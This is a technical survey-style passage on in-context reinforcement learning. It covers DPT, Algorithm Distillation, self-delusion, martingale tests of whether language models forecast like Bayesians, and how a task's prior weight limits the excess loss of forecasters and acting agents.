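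The posterior is exact only for the linear model, so if the learned features describe a task badly, the agent gets an exact posterior over the wrong hypotheses. In GLiBRL, the policy receives the posterior means, which can leave out how uncertain the agent is. That uncertainty can affect which arm is worth trying. For example, arm B has an expected payout of 0.4 before the agent has tried it. An arm known to pay with probability 0.4 has the same mean, but the agent would learn nothing from trying it, and it would never be worth playing over three steps.

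### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, turn acting into a prediction problem. They train their *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT) as follows:

1. Draw a task from the task distribution.
2. Collect a dataset of interactions with it, for example by acting at random.
3. Pick a state and label it with the best action for that task.
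4. Train the transformer to predict the label from the dataset and the state, using the log loss.

The earlier derivation for coin tosses applies here, with the label in place of the next toss. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is the posterior probability that each action is the best one. In the two-arm game, the label is B in 40 per cent of tasks, so the network learns to forecast B with probability 0.4 before any data arrive. An agent that acts by sampling from this forecast performs Thompson sampling. Sampling is essential, because an agent that always took the most probable action would play A forever. The training data do not include the number of remaining steps, so the target cannot depend on it.

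In tasks with many states, *posterior sampling* extends the idea by drawing one task and following its best policy for a whole attempt, such as one walk through a maze. An agent that drew a new task at every step might set off towards one goal and then turn back towards another. Lee and colleagues therefore prove their main theorem for a modified network that also takes the states and actions of its current attempt as input. They show that its behaviour has exactly the same distribution as posterior sampling with the task prior. The proof assumes that the network fits the training distribution perfectly and that the datasets are *compliant*, meaning that whoever chose the actions in them knew only the history and not the task.

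For a task with S states and A actions, K attempts of H steps each then have an expected total regret of at most the order of

C × H^(3/2) × S × √(A × K)

if one ignores logarithmic factors. C is a limit on how much more common any task may be at test than in training. Because the bound grows with the square root of K, four times as many attempts only double it, and the regret per attempt halves. If the test included a task outside the support of the training distribution, no finite C would suffice and the bound would guarantee nothing.

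DPT can do better than the algorithm that collected its data. Lee and colleagues trained it on *linear bandits*, slot-machine games in which each arm has fixed features and its average payout is a weighted sum of them. The weights vary from task to task. The training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. The trained network clearly outperformed that algorithm and nearly matched LinUCB, which receives the features in advance. The theory predicts this because the labels came from the true best arms and every training task was linear.

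They also compared methods in Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid where the agent earns a point only while it stands on a hidden goal. On 20 goals left out of training, DPT reached a higher final return than RL², even though RL²'s target is the Bayes-optimal policy. This is little evidence about which method has the better target, because RL² had trained to adapt within four attempts and the paper reports its return after those four, while DPT continued for many more.

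### Imitating a learning algorithm

*Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin and colleagues, 2022) trains a transformer on the learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The experimenter runs the algorithm on many tasks and records its entire history on each one, from early failures to later successes. The transformer learns to predict the next action in these histories, so its training signal is the action the algorithm took, rather than returns or the best action. To predict well, it has to reproduce how the algorithm improves as well as how it acts once it has finished learning.

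Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyse Algorithm Distillation and DPT together. In both, an "expert" supplies the actions that the network learns to predict. They prove that the best network matches the expert's action probabilities, averaged over everything the history leaves unknown. DPT's expert knows the task, so averaging over the possible tasks gives Thompson sampling. Algorithm Distillation's expert is the source algorithm, which sees only the history, so there is nothing to average and the network learns to copy the source algorithm. If that algorithm plays each arm ten times before it chooses, a perfectly trained network does the same, even when one play of B would be enough. They conclude that more data cannot make up for a source algorithm that performs badly.

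They also bound the difference in total reward between the trained network and its target over T steps. If each reward is at most 1 in size, then with high probability the difference is at most

c × T² × √R × (√(log(N × T / δ) / n) + √ε)

Here c is a constant, n is the number of training histories, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. N measures how many different algorithms the network could represent, and ε measures how far the best of these is from the target. R compares the histories in the training data with those the target would produce. In Algorithm Distillation both come from the same algorithm, so R is 1.

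R can be very large for DPT. Suppose the training data for the two-arm game come from choosing arms at random. Once Thompson sampling has tried B, it plays the better arm every time, and a random player matches each of these choices with probability one half. Over 20 steps, R is about 262,000, so the bound requires about 262,000 times as many histories to give the same guarantee as when R is 1. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so DPT may need far less data in practice. Still, the bound explains why Lin and colleagues recommend good training histories even though DPT's target doesn't depend on them.

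### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A network trained to continue recordings of experts who know the task can be excellent at predicting those experts, but when it acts on its own predictions, it can draw false conclusions from them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so anyone who watches the expert reach for box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is there. A network trained on such recordings therefore predicts a prize after every choice. When the network itself has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability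 is still 0.5.

The two ways of updating differ by one factor. After an action a and an observation o, the probability of task θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a) if an expert who knew the task chose a

P(θ) × P(o | θ, a) if the agent chose a without knowing the task

The agent's own action is an *intervention*, meaning that the agent causes it from outside the process that normally links the task to the action. The agent can still learn about the task from the action's result, but not from the fact that it chose that action.

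In a longer example, a noisy expert plays a machine with five arms. The expert chooses the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. If the agent tries an arm and gets nothing, it should divide the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other, by three. An agent that treats its own choice as an expert's also multiplies those odds by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so they double after a failure. In one simulated run of 20 steps, such an agent played the same wrong arm 19 times and earned 5 points. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues show three runs for each way of updating. The agent that treated its choices as an expert's settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, while the agent that treated its actions as interventions ended up mostly playing the best arm in all three.

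Self-delusion substantially reduces the agent's score in the two-arm game too. An expert plays A only when B is bad. A deluded agent starts with A with probability 0.6, and if it does, it concludes that B is bad and never tries it. Even if it responds perfectly whenever it starts with B, it earns about 66 points on average over 100 steps, while Thompson sampling earns about 75.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues address this with *counterfactual teaching*, which lets the network act during training. At each step the network samples its own action, which goes into its memory and affects what it observes next. The expert then shows which action it would have taken, and the loss depends on the probability the network gave that action. Because the network chose the actions in its memory without knowing the task, it learns not to infer anything about the task from them.

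Return maximisation avoids the problem in the same way, since the network generates its own histories. DPT avoids it through the compliance condition, because random actions, or those of an algorithm that uses only the history, are chosen without hidden knowledge of the task. Algorithm Distillation also avoids the problem for this reason, provided the network has access to everything on which the source algorithm based its choices. The modified DPT uses the effect deliberately. Within an attempt, it treats its own earlier actions as the best ones for the task, so it keeps acting as if the task were the one it has in effect drawn. After the attempt, the actions and their results go into the dataset, where the actions no longer count as evidence about the task.

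Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough for counterfactual teaching. If the network chooses a different action from the expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the network's action doesn't help, because that recording may come from a different task. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues leave this as an open problem and say a richer dataset would not solve it. They extend the argument to language models, which learn from text without access to all of the writers' intentions and knowledge. When a model continues its own output, it may treat its own guess as information from someone who knew. This does little harm if the observations soon reveal the task, but a lot if they are ambiguous and the model can't gather more.

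### Recent theory and a test of posterior sampling

Later theoretical work on in-context reinforcement learning considers other targets and the training process itself, addressing the gap between what a transformer could represent and what it learns in training. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof that training a language model to minimise regret directly, without labels for the best action, can produce an agent whose average regret approaches zero over time. In a one-layer network with simplified attention, the best weights implement a known algorithm with this property. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) notes that an earlier analysis covered only policy evaluation, which means estimating how good a given policy is. It extends the theory to improving the policy and claims the first convergence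 guarantees for in-context reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) holds that the theoretical case for in-context reinforcement learning is solid, but that nobody has supplied a prior over MDPs that would make training useful for arbitrary decision problems. It describes the experiments of Duan and colleagues, who drew random MDPs from a simple prior, as a partial exception. The gap is serious on the Bayesian account, because a policy can be Bayes-optimal only relative to some prior.

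Other recent work still relies on the link with posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains DPT-style training as an implicit posterior that concentrates on the true task as the dataset grows. It concentrates only if the true task is in the support and the data are informative. In the two-arm game, for example, a dataset consisting only of a million plays of A leaves the probability that B is good at 0.4.

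Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained networks have two properties that a posterior sampler must have. One is that the network's action probabilities depend on the history only through its sufficient statistic. For slot machines with Gaussian payouts of known variance, or with payouts of 0 or 1, this statistic is the number of plays and the total reward of each arm. They changed histories in ways that preserve the statistic, such as by sorting the plays by reward, and compared the network's action probabilities before and after. DPT's probabilities differed systematically in every setting they tried, across 5,000 tasks for each test.

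The other property is that the agent cannot expect its own beliefs to shift in a particular direction. In the two-arm game, a Thompson sampler plays B with probability 0.4 before it has tried it. After one play, this probability becomes 1 if B is good and 0 if it is bad, so its average is still 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*. Testing for this property requires a network that can also generate rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in histories produced by an expert algorithm such as Thompson sampling. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two. Yet in the Gaussian games, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling.

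Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a network samples from a posterior. But the tests' p-values don't show how far the networks are from Bayesian behaviour, because with 5,000 samples even a small systematic difference produces a tiny p-value. Histories sorted by reward are also very rare in training, so the loss puts little pressure on the network to respond to them correctly. Chen and colleagues, however, ruled out sensitivity to order as the main cause of the failures. They rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that order could make no difference, and both still failed when the researchers replaced individual rewards but preserved each arm's total.

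The martingale result for DPT′ is harder to interpret, because its training target may cause the failure. In the two-arm game, the best action is B only when B is good, so DPT′ learns to pair B with a reward of 1 every time. If it generates its own future from an empty history, it chooses B with probability 0.4 and then always generates a reward of 1, which raises its probability of B to 1. If it chooses A, its probability of B stays at 0.4. The average probability of B after one step is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, but a martingale requires 0.4, so even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail. This is self-delusion again, because DPT′ generates the reward as if someone who knew the task had chosen B. GDPT doesn't have this flaw when it learns from Thompson-sampling histories, so its failures are stronger evidence against exact posterior sampling.

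## Do trained networks match the Bayes-optimal solution?

Chen and colleagues' tests show that some trained networks depart from Bayesian behaviour, but not by how much. To measure this, researchers need tasks whose Bayes-optimal solution they can compute. They also have to decide what should match, because people who call a network Bayesian may mean that its outputs match those of the Bayesian solution, that its internal states match and its memory holds something equivalent to a posterior, or that it has a prior somebody could write down. A network's outputs could match without its internal states matching, and different experiments test each claim.

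### Forecasts on problems with exact answers

Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on 14 task distributions simple enough to have known solutions. In ten of them, the network predicts the next toss of a coin, the next roll of a three-sided die, or the next number from an exponential or Gaussian distribution. In the other four, it chooses between two slot machines, whose payouts are 0 or 1 in some games and Gaussian in others. Every episode lasts 20 steps. For the slot machines, they compared the network with an agent that always plays the machine with the higher *Gittins index*, a score calculated from that machine's own past payouts. This rule is optimal for endless games in which later rewards count for less, so over 20 steps it only approximates the optimal strategy.

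The researchers trained ten networks on each distribution, starting from different random weights, and tested them on 500 episodes. For prediction tasks, they summed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Bayesian forecasts and the network's over each episode. For the slot machines, they compared total rewards, because several policies can be optimal. This is a looser measure, since agents that explore differently can earn the same total. On both measures, the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent. The ten runs differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour. Networks with no recurrent memory, which saw only a short window of recent steps, did far worse.

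Counting heads and tails is an easy job for an LSTM. Genewein and colleagues set a harder one, in which the coin changes during the sequence and nobody tells the network when. Each sequence has 256 tosses. The best forecaster must average over the possible biases and also over every way of dividing the sequence into stretches with one coin each, of which there are 2^255. For two patterns of change, exact algorithms can do this efficiently:

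- *Partition Tree Weighting* (PTW) assumes that the coin changes at the midpoint with probability 0.5. If it does, the same rule applies to each half, then to each quarter, and so on. This produces four changes per sequence on average.
- LIN, an algorithm that Willems introduced in 1996, assumes that a change becomes less likely the longer a coin has been in use. The probability is 1/2 after its first toss, 1/4 after its second and 1/6 after its third.

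Genewein and colleagues generated training data from each pattern and trained five architectures: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a version of each with an added memory stack, and a transformer. They trained each network from ten random seeds and measured its regret on 10,000 new sequences, relative to a forecaster who knows every bias and change. On the LIN data, all five architectures matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly from every seed. On the PTW data, the best seed was near-optimal for every architecture except the plain recurrent network, which had a slightly larger error. Judging by the median seeds, some architectures trained less reliably than others.

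Comparing seeds helps to separate realisability from convergence. If one seed reaches the Bayesian solution and another with the same architecture does not, the architecture can represent the solution but training did not always find it. For the plain recurrent network on PTW data, either realisability or convergence may have failed. Genewein and colleagues also trained networks on stretches of uniformly random length, for which they had no exact algorithm, and the networks predicted better than LIN, the closest available formula.

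In both studies the networks kept meeting newly drawn tasks, and a limited pool of training tasks can lead to a different solution.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, extended such comparisons to tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", where the exact posterior is known and the possibilities are far too many to memorise. In one, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different output. The network sees some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new symbol. The Bayesian forecast gives equal probability to every unused output, so after 15 pairs each of the remaining five gets 0.2. Training used 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes. A transformer with 2.7 million weights came within about 0.001 bits of the exact forecast on average.

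Another wind tunnel used a *hidden Markov model*, a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on its state. Each sequence began with a description of a new model, and the transformer's forecasts were within about 0.0002 bits of the exact ones. Agarwal and colleagues describe these results as the first empirical proof that neural sequence models can realise exact Bayesian posteriors, but an average over 2,000 test sequences cannot establish that the match is exact. A network could also learn to solve the code task by spreading the probability over the unused outputs, without weighing any codes against each other.

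The architectures differed most when the task required looking up a particular earlier item. When given 16 pairs of symbols and asked for the partner of one symbol, the transformer was right every time. Mamba, a recurrent design whose memory updates depend on the input, reached 97.8 per cent, while an LSTM reached 0.5 per cent, which is about chance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but fail when the hidden state changes over time. This seems to conflict with Genewein and colleagues' finding that LSTMs tracked changing coins almost optimally. The results may differ because the rules of change stayed the same throughout Genewein and colleagues' training, so the weights could encode them. In the wind tunnel, the network had to read new rules at the start of each sequence and apply them.

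### Does the memory hold a posterior?

Even when a trained network's forecasts match the Bayesian agent's, the network may compute them differently. Mikulik and colleagues therefore treated both as *state machines*, like the one that counts heads and tails under the uniform coin distribution. The state of that coin-counting machine is a pair of counts, while the LSTM's state is a list of 64 numbers.

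One machine *simulates* another if the other machine's states can be translated into its own so that outputs and updates match. Updates match if translating a state and then feeding in the next toss gives the same state as feeding in the toss and then translating. If each machine can simulate the other, they perform equivalent computations.

With continuous states the match can only be approximate, so Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's. They fitted it on 500 episodes and tested it on another 500, measuring the error in the translated states and the difference in outputs. Translation from the LSTM to the Bayesian agent worked very well, so the Bayesian agent can simulate the LSTM. In the other direction, the outputs often differed noticeably.

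Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's summary of the past is sufficient but not minimal, since training doesn't penalise extra states. If the LSTM uses different states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, both translate to (2, 1), which then has no single translation back. Their method may also have contributed to the mismatch, because it translated a Bayesian state into only a few of the LSTM's dimensions and filled in the rest with average values.

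Low error in the translated states also calls for caution, because the error was often just as low for untrained networks. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to give every history its own state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from it. A low state error on its own therefore shows only that the network's memory contains the relevant information, which is true of almost any large memory. The translated outputs are stronger evidence, because an untrained network's outputs don't match the Bayesian ones.

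Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, training a transformer on symbols from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. An observer who knows how this source works still has to infer its current state. The observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule, and the points reached by all possible sequences form a fractal.

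Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 final-layer activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It held when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, and it collapsed when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. These controls address much of the concern about untrained networks. A linear map can stretch and rotate the activations, but it has much less freedom to create structure than Mikulik and colleagues' translator.

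They also tested whether the activations represented only the next-symbol forecast. They used a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. An observer of this source can be in 36 different belief states, many of which lead to the same next-symbol forecast. The distances between the transformer's representations closely followed the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not those between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers, and the final layer alone did not contain them all.

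This is good evidence that a small transformer can store a posterior, although only over the states of one familiar source, not over tasks. A successful linear map does not prove that the network uses the posterior it stores. To show that it does, researchers would have to alter the stored posterior and check whether the forecasts change as Bayes' rule requires.

### In-context learning as implicit inference

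Large language models are trained on ordinary text, not on a designed distribution of tasks. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this text can serve as the task distribution. In their model of pretraining, each document has a hidden *concept*, such as "short biography", that governs how its words follow one another. To predict the next word, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far.

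A prompt with examples works the same way. Suppose it reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". The examples point to a concept in which a nationality follows a name. The posterior predictive, which here averages over concepts instead of tasks, therefore favours "Polish".

Real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a prompt that does is unlikely under every concept, including the right one, and the awkward joins between examples could mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still converges on the right concept as the number of examples grows, as long as each example provides more evidence for it than the joins can remove. For instance, if an example favours the right concept over a rival by 3 bits and a join removes at most 1 bit, the odds in favour of the right concept grow at least fourfold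 with every example. Longer examples also help because they carry more evidence.

To test these ideas, Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on GINC, a small artificial dataset built from several such concepts. Both architectures learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept, which left no concept to infer, and when transitions between words were random. It also failed on prompts generated from concepts that were not in the training data.

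The proof assumes that the language model fits its training distribution perfectly, so it describes in-context learning in an ideal model and doesn't show that real models come close. This assumption matters because, in the paper's own results, larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Models with equal loss can differ in this way because the average loss puts little weight on prompts made by joining examples together, which are very rare in training.

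### The martingale test

We have no exact posterior to compare a real language model with, but any Bayesian forecaster must have certain properties whatever its prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested some of these properties on *exchangeable* data, which is data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a single coin.

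The main one is the martingale property that Chen and colleagues tested, applied here to forecasts instead of action probabilities. After heads, heads, tails, the two-coin forecaster's forecast for heads is 0.68. Suppose it generates the next toss from that forecast and treats the result as data. If the toss is heads, which has probability 0.68, the forecast rises to 0.76. If it is tails, the forecast falls to 0.50. The average is still 0.68. A forecaster can't learn anything about a coin from tosses it made up, so its forecast must not drift on average. If it does, the model is in effect inventing evidence, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucination".

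They give the example of a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported their results and a language model fills in the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it goes, a patient's predicted outcome depends on whether the model fills it in first or last.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all now several generations old. Each model saw some observations and then continued the sequence many times. They compared these continuations with those of a Bayesian model, using a 95 per cent interval to allow for chance. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when generating 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 tosses. With Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and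 GPT-4 failed on a version written in words about patients' symptoms and diseases. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian model's would.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. This holds for a precise version of the hypothesis, in which the model treats the data as exchangeable and forecasts exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But a model can fail for reasons other than bad inference. Small errors add up over a long continuation. A model with a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step will make at least one in 22 per cent of 25-step continuations and 63 per cent of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues also note this problem and kept most continuations short because of it. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain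 why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than the largest GPT-3. Instruction tuning changes the weights for purposes other than predicting text, so the log-loss argument no longer applies directly.

A model may also fail the martingale test on forecasts because it is Bayesian with a different prior. Suppose that before every toss there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody replaces the coin with a new draw from the two-coin distribution. After one head, the correct forecast is 0.66 for the next toss but only 0.51 for the toss 25 steps ahead, because by then the coin has probably changed. A perfect Bayesian with this prior would therefore fail the test. Most text is not exchangeable, so it is reasonable for a model trained on text to give some weight to the possibility that order matters, even in a list of coin tosses. Failing the test shows that the model does not forecast like a Bayesian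 who is sure the coin stays the same. That is a serious flaw in the drug trial, where the order of the patients is irrelevant.

### Other consistency tests

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that making a network ignore the order of its inputs, an obvious repair, does not guarantee the martingale property. For example, a forecaster might give heads a probability of 0.9 when heads are ahead, 0.1 when tails are ahead and 0.5 when they are level. It uses only the counts, but after a single head its forecast is 0.90, while its expected forecast after the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

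Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested a requirement that doesn't depend on exchangeability. Multiplying the correct probabilities for each word, given the words already seen, yields the same probability for a whole text whether the words are predicted forward, backward or in any other fixed order. Models that had learned the true distribution would therefore have the same total loss in every order. Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on scientific text in forward, backward and scrambled orders. The forward and backward models largely agreed, but the scrambled ones differed strongly from both, so at least some of these networks must not have learned the best predictor. Luo and colleagues traced the differences to self-attention, which favoured certain positions and nearby words.

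Some researchers now try to enforce Bayesian behaviour. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) measures a language model's uncertainty with a method that assumes the model is Bayesian. This assumption holds only approximately in long continuations, so the method encourages the model to ignore order and filters out non-Bayesian continuations.

### How much do the violations cost?

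Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference but argue that it is more useful to measure how much these effects add to the log loss. Suppose the correct forecast for a coin toss is 0.68, and a model gives 0.63 when it reads the examples in one order and 0.73 when it reads them in another. The ten-point gap is easy to detect, but it adds less than 0.01 bits per toss to the log loss on average. Averaging the two forecasts would remove this excess loss. Chlon and colleagues prove more generally that the expected excess loss from a single order equals the excess loss of the averaged forecast plus a further loss from not averaging.

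They measured the excess loss of two Qwen2.5 models over a Bayesian forecaster, after mixing 1 per cent of a uniform forecast into each model's own to rule out extreme losses. After 256 binary symbols, the excess was 0.020 bits per symbol for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 for the one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The smaller model did worse at regression, where it had to continue a list of number pairs. Its excess loss for the next digit was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

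The 0.020 bits that the model loses by departing from Bayes' rule are about 2 per cent of the one-bit loss on a fair coin. But they are several times what a Bayesian forecaster loses by not knowing the coin's bias, which after 256 tosses is typically only about 0.003 bits per toss.

These measurements are compatible with the results of Falck and colleagues. Chlon and colleagues score one forecast at a time on given data, so errors don't carry over to the next forecast. In the martingale test, the model receives its own outputs as data, so errors can build up. A language model may therefore be close enough to Bayesian to predict the next patient but still be unreliable for simulating the other 50.

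### Can anyone name the prior?

In the controlled experiments, trained networks do match the Bayes-optimal solution. The experimenter chose the prior, so we can tell from the forecasts whether the network learned it. Most of the evidence comes from the first few steps of an episode, before the data outweigh the prior. Mikulik and colleagues trained some networks on coins whose biases were uniformly distributed, where the first forecast for heads should be 1/2, and others on coins that mostly favour tails, where it should be 1/6. They summed the divergence from the optimal forecasts over the whole episode, so a wrong prior would have added to the total from the first step. Genewein and colleagues found that networks learned a richer prior just as specifically. Networks trained on LIN data performed much like the LIN algorithm, even on data with a different pattern of change.

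For a language model, one can hope to find at most an *effective prior*, the prior that best describes its behaviour. The consistency tests bear on this more directly than on the other two claims. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a forecaster gives the same data the same probability in any order, for sequences of any length, it forecasts exactly as if it had a prior over fixed sources. A model that fails the martingale test can't be forecasting this way, so no prior over coins with fixed biases reproduces its forecasts exactly, though one may still describe them well.

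Long sequences reveal little about which prior that is. After 180 heads in 256 tosses, the uniform prior gives a 0.7016 probability of heads on the next toss, and the prior that Chlon and colleagues used as their reference, which favours extreme biases, gives 0.7023. Falck and colleagues use this insensitivity to keep their conclusions from depending on the prior in their reference model. The same insensitivity means that a close match after 256 symbols isn't evidence for any particular prior.

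Short sequences are more informative. Chlon and colleagues compared the models with a forecaster that repeats the observed frequencies, and the models were closer to the Bayesian forecasts, most clearly when there was little data. This is a weak test, because after one observation the frequency forecaster gives every other symbol a probability of zero. The order-averaged forecasts gave symbols not yet seen a total probability of up to 0.68. With four possible symbols and one observation, the reference prior gives them 0.50 and a uniform prior 0.60. In at least some contexts, then, the model gave unseen symbols more probability than either prior would, so its effective prior was neither of them.

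## What does the task prior decide?

A task's prior weight limits how much a forecaster can lose by not knowing which task it faces, and this limit rises only slowly as the task gets rarer. An agent that has to act can lose much more on a rare task, because it may never collect the evidence that would correct its beliefs. The forecaster's limit does not apply to tasks with zero prior weight, which need a separate theory.

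### What a rare task costs a forecaster

The limit follows from the mixture over tasks, P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ). Suppose the true task θ* has prior weight w. The sum contains the term w × P(x | θ*), and none of the other terms is negative, so

P(x) ≥ w × P(x | θ*)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log P(x) ≤ −log P(x | θ*) + log(1/w)

The left-hand side is the Bayesian forecaster's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of a forecaster who knew the task from the start. The Bayesian forecaster's *excess loss* is therefore at most log(1/w). Ortega and colleagues give the same inequality divided by the number of steps, but their printed version is missing a minus sign on the right-hand side.

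If a task makes up 1 in 1,000 of the training tasks, a Bayesian predictor that uses this frequency as its prior has a total log loss on the task at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats higher than a predictor that knows the task from the start. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) This limit holds for every sequence, not just on average, and does not grow with the sequence's length.

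Bayes' rule also gives the exact excess loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the task's posterior probability to its prior weight w. If the forecaster becomes certain of the task, the excess loss is log(1/w). If ten tasks, each with weight 1 in 1,000, produce identical data, the forecaster can never tell them apart. Each task's posterior probability is then at most 1/10, so the excess loss is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

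Prior weights add up to 1, so faster adaptation to some tasks means slower adaptation to others. With 1,024 equally likely tasks, an agent's extra log loss from not knowing the task in advance is at most 10 bits. If one task gets half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, its limit falls to 1 bit and the limit for each of the others rises to 11. Covering rare tasks raises the limits for common tasks much less. Moving 1 per cent of the weight from the common tasks to a million equally weighted rare ones raises the limit for each common task by only 0.01 nats and gives each rare task a limit of 18.4 nats.

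### When the forecaster is only nearly Bayesian

This calculation assumes that the forecaster matches the mixture exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what happens when a network only comes close. Let η be the gap between the network's expected loss and the mixture's, in bits over the whole sequence. This gap is an average over tasks. On a single task of weight w, the network's expected excess loss over someone who knows the task can be as high as the order of log(1/w) + η/w. More precisely, they prove that it is at most

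1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w) bits

Suppose η is 0.01 bits. For a task of weight 1 in 1,000, the two terms in the brackets are about 10 bits each. For a task of weight 1 in 1,000,000, the first is about 20 bits and the second is 10,000 bits.

The second term is so large because errors on a rare task barely affect the training loss. Li and Teng show this with a fixed binary sequence whose opening has a very small probability, q, under the mixture. Their network matches the mixture except that it forecasts 50:50 for N steps after this opening. These forecasts add at most q × N bits to its expected loss. If q is one in a million, 10,000 such forecasts in a row add at most 0.01 bits. The construction doesn't show that gradient descent would produce such a network.

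### Why a rare task can cost an acting agent more

In the two-arm game, A pays 0.6 points per step on average, a good B pays 1 and a bad B pays nothing. Suppose now that B is good with probability p instead of 0.4. Over n steps, playing B first and then the better arm earns p × n + (1 − p) × 0.6 × (n − 1) on average, compared with 0.6n for playing A throughout. Trying B therefore pays only if

n > 1.5 × (1 − p) / p

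| Prior weight of a good B | Most a Bayesian forecaster can lose on a task of this weight | Shortest episode in which trying B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 nats | 3 steps |
| 0.1 | 2.3 nats | 14 steps |
| 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 149 steps |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 1,499 steps |

For p = 0.01, the threshold is 148.5 steps, so an agent trained with this prior on episodes of 100 steps never tries B. Its belief that B is good stays at 0.01. In tasks where B is good, it earns 60 points on average instead of 100.

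The agent's policy is still the best one for its prior. Trying B would gain 40 points in one task out of 100 and lose 0.6 points in each of the other 99, an average loss of about 0.2 points per task. The policy becomes a problem when good Bs are more common at test than in training. If half of the test tasks have a good B, the agent still earns 60 points per task, while an agent trained on the test distribution would try B first and average 79.7.

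The opposite mistake loses far fewer points here. An agent that believes half of all Bs are good, when only 1 in 100 is, tries B once per episode and loses about 0.2 points on average. The optimistic agent soon finds out it was wrong, whereas the pessimistic one never does. Optimism would lose more points than pessimism if playing a bad B ended the episode.

Thompson sampling is less vulnerable to the pessimistic prior. It plays B with probability 0.01 at each step until it first tries B, so it has a 63 per cent chance of trying B within 100 steps. When B is good, it earns about 75 points on average. However, it explores slightly too much when the prior is right.

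### How much return a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a general limit for Thompson sampling. They measure how wrong a prior is by its *total-variation distance* (TV) from the true one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give to any set of tasks. Let H be the number of steps, and let G be the largest possible gap between the average payouts of the best and worst arms. Using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

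2 × H² × TV × G

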